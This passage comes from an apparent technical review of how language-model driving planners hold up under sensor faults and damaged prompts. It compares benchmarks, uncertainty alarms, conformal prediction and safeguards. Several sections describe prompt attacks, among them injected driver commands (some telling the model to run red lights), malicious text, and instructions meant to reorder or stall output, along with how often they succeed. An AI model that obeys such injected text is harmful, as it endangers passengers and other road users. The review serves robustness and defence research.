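| RoboDriveVLM | 0.39 → 0.44 m | 0.14% | 0.25% | 0.16% | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.18% | 0.16% |

Liao and colleagues conclude that systems with a language model are more robust to sensor damage than UniAD and VAD. They base this conclusion mainly on the ratios MCL2 and MCC. UniAD's MCC reaches 908 per cent under blur, partly because its collision rate on clean input is low.

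The plain collision rates give weaker support. DriveVLM collided less often than VAD in snow, rain and blur, but more often in darkness, brightness and fog. OpenEMMA collided more often than VAD in four of the six conditions. Only RoboDriveVLM was clearly better than the systems without a language model, and Liao and colleagues designed it themselves. (A further version, which adapts itself to the damage, had even fewer collisions.)

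Liao and colleagues also used their own versions of the two rival language-driven systems. They rebuilt DriveVLM from its published description because neither its code nor its full training data was public. For OpenEMMA, they followed the public code but used the same underlying model as RoboDriveVLM. They trained both systems only on the final planning step because nuScenes has no correct answers for the earlier steps, in which the systems describe the scene and pick out important objects. Using one underlying model makes the comparison more even, but a weak result may reflect the rebuilt version rather than the original design.

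### Steady scores without steady vision

DriveVLM also receives the car's positions over the past two seconds, and OpenEMMA also receives its speeds and curvatures over the past five. If the car has driven straight at 10 m/s for the last few seconds, a system with its cameras covered can still use this history to predict that the car will probably be about 30 m further along in another three.

OpenEMMA's results are similar. Its L2 error was between 1.07 and 1.11 m at every severity of every kind of sensor damage. In darkness it was 1.09 m at both the mildest and hardest levels, whereas a system that depended on the image should do worse as the image gets darker.

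OpenEMMA's clean error of 0.95 m is the only score that doesn't fit the others. With damaged prompts and undamaged images, its error was still between 1.06 and 1.10 m. Every kind of damage, however mild, seems to have added the same 10 to 15 centimetres. Perhaps the clean run used slightly different settings. Repeating it would show whether the damage increased OpenEMMA's error at all.

RoboDriveVLM's results depend much more on severity. In mild and moderate darkness, its L2 error was 0.39 and 0.40 m, almost the same as on clean input. At the hardest level, the error jumped to 0.91 m and the collision rate rose from 0.14 to 0.46 per cent. The average L2 error of 0.57 m does not show this sudden drop in performance in very dark conditions.

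That failure is surprising because the lidar data was undamaged. Liao and colleagues left it alone in this test because darkness doesn't affect lidar. The lidar and radar clearly helped in moderate darkness, where the camera-only version had an error of 0.56 m. At the hardest level, the camera-only version's error was 0.89 m, slightly lower than the error of the version with all the sensors. Having a second sensor is evidently not enough unless the model relies on it when the first one fails.

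In fog, where the researchers also degraded the lidar data, the extra sensors still reduced the error at the hardest level from 0.75 m to 0.44 m.

### Damaged prompts

The researchers damaged the prompts in five ways. They inserted, deleted and reordered random characters to imitate bit errors, and deleted whole words to imitate lost data packets. They also appended sudden commands from the driver, such as "Turn right immediately", or snatches of conversation between passengers. The fifth kind of damage was malicious text.

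Each table cell lists the L2 error in metres, the collision rate in per cent and the number of invalid outputs out of 5,869.

| Damage to the prompt | DriveVLM | OpenEMMA | RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | RoboDriveVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.69 / 0.29 / 3 | 0.95 / 0.58 / 51 | 0.43 / 0.18 / 0 | 0.39 / 0.14 / 0 |
| wrong characters | 1.83 / 0.59 / 19 | 1.08 / 0.56 / 58 | 0.44 / 0.17 / 0 | 0.42 / 0.16 / 0 |
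| missing words | 0.80 / 0.38 / 7 | 1.06 / 0.54 / 51 | 1.92 / 1.10 / 0 | 1.35 / 0.63 / 0 |
| driver's command | 0.69 / 0.35 / 5 | 1.08 / 0.55 / 37 | 0.49 / 0.28 / 1 | 0.43 / 0.23 / 0 |
| passengers' conversation | 0.71 / 0.29 / 101 | 1.06 / 0.55 / 2,919 | 0.48 / 0.20 / 7 | 0.44 / 0.15 / 0 |

Malicious text made between 11 and 50 per cent of the outputs invalid in these four systems.

Liao and colleagues conclude that language-driven systems are highly vulnerable to prompt damage. The worst results in the table support this, but most results show little change. Each system was vulnerable to a different kind of damage. Wrong characters more than doubled DriveVLM's error and missing words more than tripled RoboDriveVLM's, but each kind of damage hardly affected the other system. Passengers' conversation made half of OpenEMMA's outputs unusable but had little effect on the other systems' paths.

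Prompt damage and sensor damage also have no common scale, so it is unclear what it would mean for prompt damage to be worse. A tester could reverse the ranking by deleting fewer words or adding more fog. It would be more useful for an engineer to know how often each fault happens in a real car.

The causes of the failures are also uncertain. Liao and colleagues suggest that errors build up in DriveVLM and OpenEMMA because both reason through several rounds of text, but that doesn't explain why wrong characters affected only DriveVLM so badly. The random edits may instead have changed numbers in DriveVLM's prompt. If the damaged text includes the car's past positions, one extra digit can shift a recorded position by tens of metres. The failure would then amount to a sensor fault, which a simple check of the numbers could catch.

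Missing words are a more convincing case of damaged language. With words missing from the prompt, RoboDriveVLM still returned a well-formed path for every frame, but the camera-only version's collision rate rose to six times its value with clean inputs. The software had no obvious sign that anything was wrong, whereas an invalid output is easy to detect and the car can respond by falling back on its last valid path or slowing down.

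Commands from the driver changed RoboDriveVLM's average path very little (0.39 to 0.43 m), but its collision rate three seconds ahead rose from 0.30 to 0.52 per cent. That is roughly 31 frames instead of 18, so chance may account for part of the increase. Still, a small average change can include a few sharp turns into other traffic. Some commands also told the model to run red lights, and neither measure would detect this at an empty junction.

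None of the five kinds of damage is a paraphrase, so RoboDriveBench doesn't show how these systems respond when an intact prompt is reworded. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* tested paraphrased questions, and its models gave highly consistent answers. This consistency is only limited reassurance, because a model that tends to answer no to everything will also be consistent.

### Why these tests cannot count crashes

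A question-answering test does not simulate driving. A wrong answer about a parked car behind the ego vehicle loses as many points as one about a child in front of it. Even a right answer does not guarantee a safe action, because a planner's action may not follow from its words, as in Llama's reply to the example frame.

Path prediction is closer to driving, but the recording gives the model help it wouldn't have on a road. The past positions come from a competent human driver who saw the scene clearly. If a lorry stops ahead, the human starts to brake, and the recent speeds already show it. A model that can't detect the lorry can continue the braking and get a good score. In live driving, the past positions would be the model's own. If it hadn't detected the lorry, they would show a steady speed, and continuing at that speed would cause a crash. The recording also puts the car back on the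 human's path at every frame, so small errors never accumulate.

### Shadows and marks on the road in live driving

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such drift in the CARLA simulator. They built scenes with shadows, reflections, road damage, tyre marks, rails and other features that a camera-based system could mistake for lane lines. Unlike fog, these features leave the image sharp but make part of it misleading.

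LMDrive drove through eight such scenes, five times each. Every run started 5 to 10 m before the misleading feature. A run counted as a failure if the car moved more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 seconds. LMDrive's failure rate was 77.5 per cent with the features and 11.25 per cent without them.

It is unclear exactly what these percentages measure. In 40 runs, 31 failures would give 77.5 per cent, but 11.25 per cent would require four and a half failures. The lower rate could mean nine failures in 80 runs, or it may be a share of frames, which is how Zhang and colleagues report one result for OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. The difference between the two rates is far too large to be due to rounding or ordinary chance, but eight scenes are a small basis for a general failure rate.

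A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.75 m of space on each side, so a shift of 0.285 m leaves it well inside the lane, and a failure in this test does not by itself mean a crash. In RoboDriveBench, an error of that size would be smaller than the best system's average error on clean input. But if the car kept drifting at the same rate, it would reach the line after about 6.6 seconds. In one of the scenes, rails on the road led LMDrive to hit the roadside. The test shows that misleading features disturb LMDrive's steering and that this can end in a crash, but it does not show how often, because Zhang and colleagues give no collision rate for LMDrive.

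The same study shows that a question-answering test may reveal little of this. Four other VLMs answered questions about scenes with and without the misleading features, and the features lowered their ChatGPT-graded scores by only about 2 points on average. Shadows lowered them by about half a point. The comparison with LMDrive isn't entirely fair, since it was not among these four models, which Zhang and colleagues had trained further on their own scenes.

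Zhang and colleagues also ran small robot vehicles on a model road, where success meant completing the route without a collision. A vehicle that used VLMs succeeded in 23 of 40 runs without misleading features and in 4 of 40 with shadows or imitation road damage. Another vehicle, which used a conventional lane detector and no language model, fell from 32 successful runs to 9. Both became much less reliable, so the language model is probably not the main cause of the decline. The vehicles also differed in sensors, steering and baseline success, so it is impossible to tell from these runs which kind of system handles a misleading road better.

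## Warning signs and safeguards

Knowing that a planner wavers in certain situations only helps on the road if the car can recognise such a situation before it acts. Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether their search results could serve as an alarm for wavering:

1. A program finds the searched frame whose description is most similar to the current scene.
2. From that frame's search tree, it takes the five perturbation states in which the planner's answers had the lowest entropy.
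3. It calculates the entropy of the stored answers from those five states and predicts wavering if the value is above a threshold.

The prediction is fast because it needs no new answer from the language model. To check it, the researchers ran the planner on the current scene with the same five settings. They counted the moment as uncertain if the answers included three or more different actions.

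This test covers only the settings that kept the planner steadiest in a similar scene, and these may not match the prompt the car is using. For instance, if the car has just lost its speed readings, the five settings may all include speeds. Looking up the state that matches the car's working sensors would be more useful, but the car would have to know which sensors had failed.

### How good the alarm was

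The false positive rate is the share of steady moments at which the alarm goes off anyway. The other published score is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of uncertain moments caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen uncertain moment gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen steady one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50 per cent and a perfect alarm gives 100. For an alarm with only two outputs, on and off, the formula is

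AUC = (share of uncertain moments caught + 1 − false positive rate) / 2.

Chakraborty and colleagues publish percentages without counts, but counts that fit them are easy to find. For Llama, 84.8, 90.9 and 81.8 per cent of moments were uncertain in the three tests, which fits 28, 30 and 27 out of 33 and leaves five, three and six steady moments. The table gives the results for entropy-guided searches, with counts reconstructed this way in the last two columns.

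| Planner and search | AUC | False positive rate | Uncertain moments caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Whole | 63.2% | 20.0% | 13 of 28 | 1 of 5 |
| Llama, Deep | 45.0% | 100.0% | 27 of 30 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama, Shallow | 87.9% | 16.6% | 25 of 27 | 1 of 6 |
| Dolphin, Whole | 56.2% | 40.0% | 21 of 40 | 8 of 20 |
| Dolphin, Deep | 73.0% | 9.0% | 27 of 49 | 1 of 11 |
| Dolphin, Shallow | 66.6% | 16.6% | 24 of 48 | 2 of 12 |
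| Qwen, Whole | 85.1% | 10.5% | 21 of 26 | 2 of 19 |
| Qwen, Deep | 68.5% | 12.9% | 7 of 14 | 4 of 31 |
| Qwen, Shallow | 73.2% | 25.0% | 15 of 21 | 6 of 24 |

For Llama's shallow search, for example, the formula gives (25/27 + 5/6) / 2 = 87.9 per cent. The on/off formula fits every row, so the researchers probably calculated each AUC at a single threshold. (Llama's percentages would also fit 66 moments with twice as many steady ones, but the five test drives yielded only about 55.)

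Llama's false positive rates mean very little because there are so few steady moments. With only three, the rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent. One false alarm in six steady moments gives a 95 per cent interval from below 1 to 64 per cent, and three in three gives one from 29 to 100 per cent, so the two results could come from equally good alarms. Llama's AUCs are almost as unreliable, because moving one steady moment across the threshold changes them by 8 to 17 percentage points. When diversity guided the shallow search instead of entropy, Llama's AUC was 51.6 per cent, close to guessing.

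Qwen's results are better evidence that the alarm works, since all three AUCs are well above 50 and are based on 19 to 31 steady moments. They don't show which search is best. The gap between 85.1 and 68.5 is borderline even if every moment is treated as independent, and successive moments from one drive aren't independent. With diversity as the guide, the deep search scored highest (86.6) and the full search scored only 69.8.

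Even the best Qwen alarm would be hard to use in a car. It went off at 23 of 45 moments and missed 5 of the 26 uncertain ones. At that rate, a car that decides once per second would have to hand over control about every two seconds. An alarm this frequent is more useful before deployment, as a sign that the model is unsuitable for driving.

It also predicts only inconsistent answers. In the live drives, prompts that made Qwen's answers less consistent did not noticeably lower its reward, so catching every uncertain moment might prevent few crashes.

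### Asking several times

A car can also check directly for inconsistent answers by sending the planner the same prompt several times and comparing the results. Many methods for black-box models work this way because they need only the text of the replies.

Asking the model for several answers takes more time or more hardware. If one answer takes 2.2 seconds, five in a row take 11 seconds, in which a car at 25 m/s travels 275 metres. Running five copies of the model in parallel avoids most of that delay but takes roughly five times the computing power, and the car still has to wait for the slowest copy.

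Five answers are also too few to find rare mistakes. If a planner accelerates into danger 10 per cent of the time, a tester needs 29 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it do so at least once.

Acting on the majority answer reduces mistakes only if the planner is usually right. Suppose it chooses between braking and accelerating, and accelerating is wrong. If it accelerates 20 per cent of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong 6 per cent of the time. If it accelerates 60 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 68 per cent of the time, so voting makes mistakes more common.

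Checking repeated answers for disagreement doesn't catch a planner that gives the same wrong answer every time. Llama, given only noisy speeds, answered "accelerate" five times, so the check found no disagreement. Setting the temperature to 0 can also hide errors, because the model then gives nearly the same reply to an unchanged prompt every time, whether or not it is right.

Shuffling the details in the prompt before each of the five queries would reveal decisions that depend on their order, even at a temperature of 0. A false sensor reading would still go undetected, because it would appear in all five prompts.

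### Using the model's own confidence

A tester who can see token probabilities can measure a model's confidence from a single answer. Mammen and colleagues tested whether such confidence measures remain reliable when camera images are damaged. Among other measures, they used the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90 per cent confident in each of 100 answers and gets 60 right, the gap is 30 percentage points.

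They also calculated an AUC, which here is the chance that a correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a wrong one. The uncertainty score combines the spread of the model's probabilities with the contribution of the relevant parts of the image. The table shows both measures for NuScenes-QA-mini, the question set on which glare did the most damage.

| Model | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, glare | AUC, clean | AUC, glare |
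|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.5 | 63.4 | 67.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 54.7 | 63.3 | 63.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 29.5 | 40.4 | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 10B | 19.1 | 21.9 | 51.7% | 55.2% |
| DriveFusionQA 4B | 23.8 | 22.0 | 61.6% | 54.9% |

Qwen3.5 was right 42.1 per cent of the time on clean images and 29.5 per cent under glare. If the whole gap between its confidence and its accuracy is overconfidence, its average confidence was about 92 per cent on clean images (42.1 + 49.5) and 93 per cent under glare (29.5 + 63.4). So its confidence didn't fall with its accuracy, and an alarm triggered by low confidence would not have gone off.

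The AUCs are poor too. Under glare, LLaVA-OneVision's score was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Alpamayo had the smallest calibration error on both kinds of image, but on clean images its score was no better than chance. A model's average confidence can be close to its average accuracy even if its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

Mammen and colleagues also tried a remedy, Visual Evidence Augmentation, which uses the model's own attention to strengthen the parts of the image that seem relevant. Under glare, it recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 points Qwen3.5 had lost on NuScenes-QA-mini, but it lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on that benchmark under every condition. On the driving theory questions, it raised Alpamayo's accuracy by 7 to 8 points but made its confidence less reliable, which is a problem if a safety system depends on that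 confidence.

The method added less than a second per question on three of the four question sets and up to 3 seconds on the fourth. All of these results come from answers to questions, so they don't show whether the same models' confidence in a driving path would be any better.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a confidence score into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate, even if the score is badly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots in a method called KnowNo. The language model proposes several actions as a multiple-choice question and gives each option a probability. The robot acts if only one option is plausible enough and asks a person for help if several are.

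The method sets the bar for "plausible enough" from past cases. An invented driving example shows how:

1. A tester collects *N* = 99 scenes with known correct actions and chooses an acceptable error rate, *ε* = 0.1.
2. For each scene, the tester calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
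3. The tester sorts the scores and takes number ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉, here the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.75.
4. In a new scene, the planner keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

If the model gives "decelerate" a score of 0.55 and "idle" 0.30, both stay in the set and the car requests help. If it gives "accelerate" 0.92, only that action stays in the set and the car accelerates.

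The method guarantees that the set contains the correct action at least 90 per cent of the time, assuming that the new scene and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same mixture of situations in no particular order. The 90 per cent is an average over all scenes, so the method can still do badly in one kind of scene. If dense traffic makes up a fifth of the scenes, the set could miss the correct action in half of them and still meet the guarantee, as long as it contains the correct action in all the other scenes.

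For a car that decides every second, 90 per cent per decision is far too low. If errors were independent, the sets for 30 decisions in a row would all contain the correct action only 4 per cent of the time. A tester would need to use a much smaller *ε* or calibrate on whole drives. Asking for help is also harder for a car on a motorway, because it can't wait for an answer as a robot arm usually can.

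KnowNo uses token probabilities, which are unavailable from a black-box model. A tester could instead score each action by the share of repeated answers that name it. The guarantee holds for any score, but a crude one produces larger sets of possible actions and more requests for help. If the correct action never appears among the repeated answers in more than 10 per cent of the calibration scenes, the score needed to include an action drops to zero, so every set contains every action and the car always asks for help. Calibration can therefore expose a confidently wrong planner that repeated sampling alone would miss, provided that the calibration scenes include such cases.

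A sensor fault can invalidate the guarantee because the new scenes no longer resemble the old ones. If the model stays 92 per cent sure of "accelerate" after the speeds disappear, the 0.25 threshold still allows that action, even if it is no longer right. Qwen3.5's confidence stayed steady under glare, which suggests this risk is realistic.

Adding faulty scenes to the calibration set gives limited protection. If faults affect 1 per cent of scenes, the method could fail in all of them and still meet its overall guarantee of 90 per cent. Calibrating separately for each fault would solve this, but it would require 23,760 labelled scenes (99 for each of the highway study's 240 perturbation states), and the car would also have to recognise which fault it had.

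### Handing over to another driver

An alarm is only useful if the car can then do something safer. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest switching to a safer controller, such as a human driver or a remote operator, or training the model to act more conservatively when information is missing, but they tested neither option.

A simpler controller isn't automatically safer. In Jia and Li's merging task, the ten-line script that kept its distance from the car ahead crashed more often than GPT-4o-mini did. A fallback controller should also ideally have its own sensor, because it may make the same mistake as the language model if it reads the same faulty list of cars.

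The handover also has to happen early enough. In the example frame, the gap to the car ahead closes in 0.89 seconds, probably too soon for a human driver who hasn't been watching the road. By then only automatic braking could help, and it needs just the distance and the closing speed, not the language model's uncertainty.

### Checking what an action would lead to

Simulating the next few seconds can reveal a dangerous action even when the planner's confidence in that action is high. REINS, the rule-based design mentioned earlier, uses predictions this way during the drive.

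Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GAPL*, use simulated consequences mainly for training. GPT-4.1-nano estimates four effects of each possible action: reward, crash risk, energy use and comfort. A separate network, trained on simulated drives, predicts the same four. For crash risk over *L* steps, its training target is

*P* = 1 − Π (1 − *p*ₗ),

where *p*ₗ is the risk at step *l*. A risk of 1 per cent at each of ten steps, for example, adds up to 9.6 per cent. Another component learns to correct the language model's estimates towards the simulation-based ones. Both sets of estimates then feed into the reward for a conventional driving program that learns by trial and error, and this program chooses the actions.

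The table shows the share of highway-env episodes that ended in a collision. SayCan prompts a language model for actions directly, and LLMCWM, the strongest competitor, combines a language model with a learned model of cause and effect.

| Road | SayCan | LLMCWM | GAPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| highway | 9.36% | 3.11% | 2.18% |
| merge | 9.52% | 3.58% | 2.72% |
| roundabout | 10.59% | 5.38% | 4.74% |
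| intersection | 11.76% | 5.79% | 5.18% |

GAPL had between a quarter and a half as many collisions as SayCan. Simulated consequences may not account for all of this large reduction, because GAPL also takes the final choice of action away from the language model. Two driving programs without a language model also beat SayCan on every road. Cui and colleagues removed GAPL's parts one at a time, but reported only path errors and reward for that comparison, not collisions. The average path error rose by 3.05 without the simulation and by 1.74 without the language model, so the simulation seems to matter more.

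A simulation's accuracy depends on its starting point, and it can't include a car that the perception software has missed. Cui and colleagues also list three limits of their prediction network. It stops learning before the driving program starts, so it may do worse in situations the program later encounters. It learns from a simulator, which differs from real roads, and it does not cover traffic rules.

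### Fixing the form of the answer

Language models usually write from left to right, so an instruction in the prompt can make them skip a step or never reach the driving decision. *dVLM-AD* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by using a form with fixed headings and blanks for the objects in view, an explanation, the intended behaviour and the path. Its diffusion language model fills in the blanks over several passes and can use the text on both sides of each blank.

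The tests used two kinds of harmful text, added to the navigation command. One was an instruction to give the path before describing the scene, and the other was meant to keep the model reasoning until it had no space left for a path. The comparison model, VLM-AD, used the same driving data but generated its output from left to right. The table gives the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over five seconds of recorded driving.

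| Text added to the command | VLM-AD | dVLM-AD |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.34 m | 2.51 m |
| path first | 3.17 m | 2.60 m |
| endless reasoning | 11.41 m | 2.59 m |

The disturbances succeeded in 100 and 95 per cent of cases against VLM-AD and never against dVLM-AD. This follows almost directly from the design of dVLM-AD, which fills in a form that fixes the order of the output and reserves space for the path. The form protects against commands that disrupt the format, but the model can still enter a wrong path. The two models also start from different base models, so the form may not explain the whole difference.

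The length of a blank in the form can affect the model's decision. An early version reserved five word fragments for the sideways manoeuvre, and the model chose "right lane change", the longest phrase, in 43 per cent of cases, apparently because it filled the space. Ma and colleagues fixed this by letting the model use fewer fragments than the form reserved. A score for how well the stated sideways manoeuvre matched the predicted path rose from 26.5 to 85.7 per cent.

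The method needs control over how the model generates text. With a black-box model, a tester can only check the format afterwards and ask again, as the highway study's script does when it finds no valid action number.

### Extra sensors and adaptation

With lidar and radar, RoboDriveVLM made smaller average errors than its camera-only version, but darkness and missing words in the prompt still raised them well above their level on clean inputs. Liao and colleagues also added test-time adaptation, which adjusts the model's weights to the conditions it meets. The model plans one path from the cameras, one from the lidar and one from all sensors together. The method then trains the model towards the path to whose text the model assigns the highest probability, so nobody has to supply the correct path.

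| Condition | Collision rate without adaptation | Collision rate with adaptation | Invalid outputs without adaptation | Invalid outputs with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| darkness | 0.25% | 0.19% | – | – |
| fog | 0.17% | 0.14% | – | – |
| missing words | 0.63% | 0.47% | 0 | 25 |
| driver's command | 0.23% | 0.13% | 0 | 0 |
| malicious text | 0.10% | 0.12% | 2,916 | 32 |

Adaptation helped most clearly against malicious text, where it eliminated nearly all invalid outputs. The collision rate there rose slightly, but it now includes thousands of frames that previously had no path to score, so the rise does not indicate worse driving. With missing words, the path error halved from 1.35 to 0.67 m, but the collision rate was still more than three times the 0.14 per cent rate with clean inputs. In fog, the adapted model collided slightly less often, but its average path error rose from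 0.41 to 0.44 m.

Trusting the most probable path is risky because, if the model is confidently wrong, adaptation reinforces the mistake. Liao and colleagues themselves criticise older adaptation methods on the grounds that language models are nearly always confident.

The adaptation used 32 samples and took place before the test drive. A car that enters a tunnel would have to collect new samples and retrain, then adjust again at the exit. At nuScenes' rate of two labelled frames per second, collecting 32 frames would take 16 seconds. The method also requires access to the model's weights and token probabilities, so it cannot be used on a black-box model.

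### From research models to road cars

Some of this work comes from companies that build cars or their computers. Two of the calibration study's four researchers work at Mercedes-Benz, and most of the dVLM-AD team works at NVIDIA. Mammen and colleagues included NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 because of its production-oriented design, but they tested its answers to questions, not its driving.

Outsiders can't easily repeat such tests on commercial systems because, as Liao and colleagues note, most driving systems built on vision-language models are closed. A weakness in a rebuilt version such as theirs may not exist in the product, where a separate braking system could also prevent a crash that the language model alone would cause. To judge a road car, a tester would need to disturb the input of the complete vehicle and record both what the language model chose and what the car then did.
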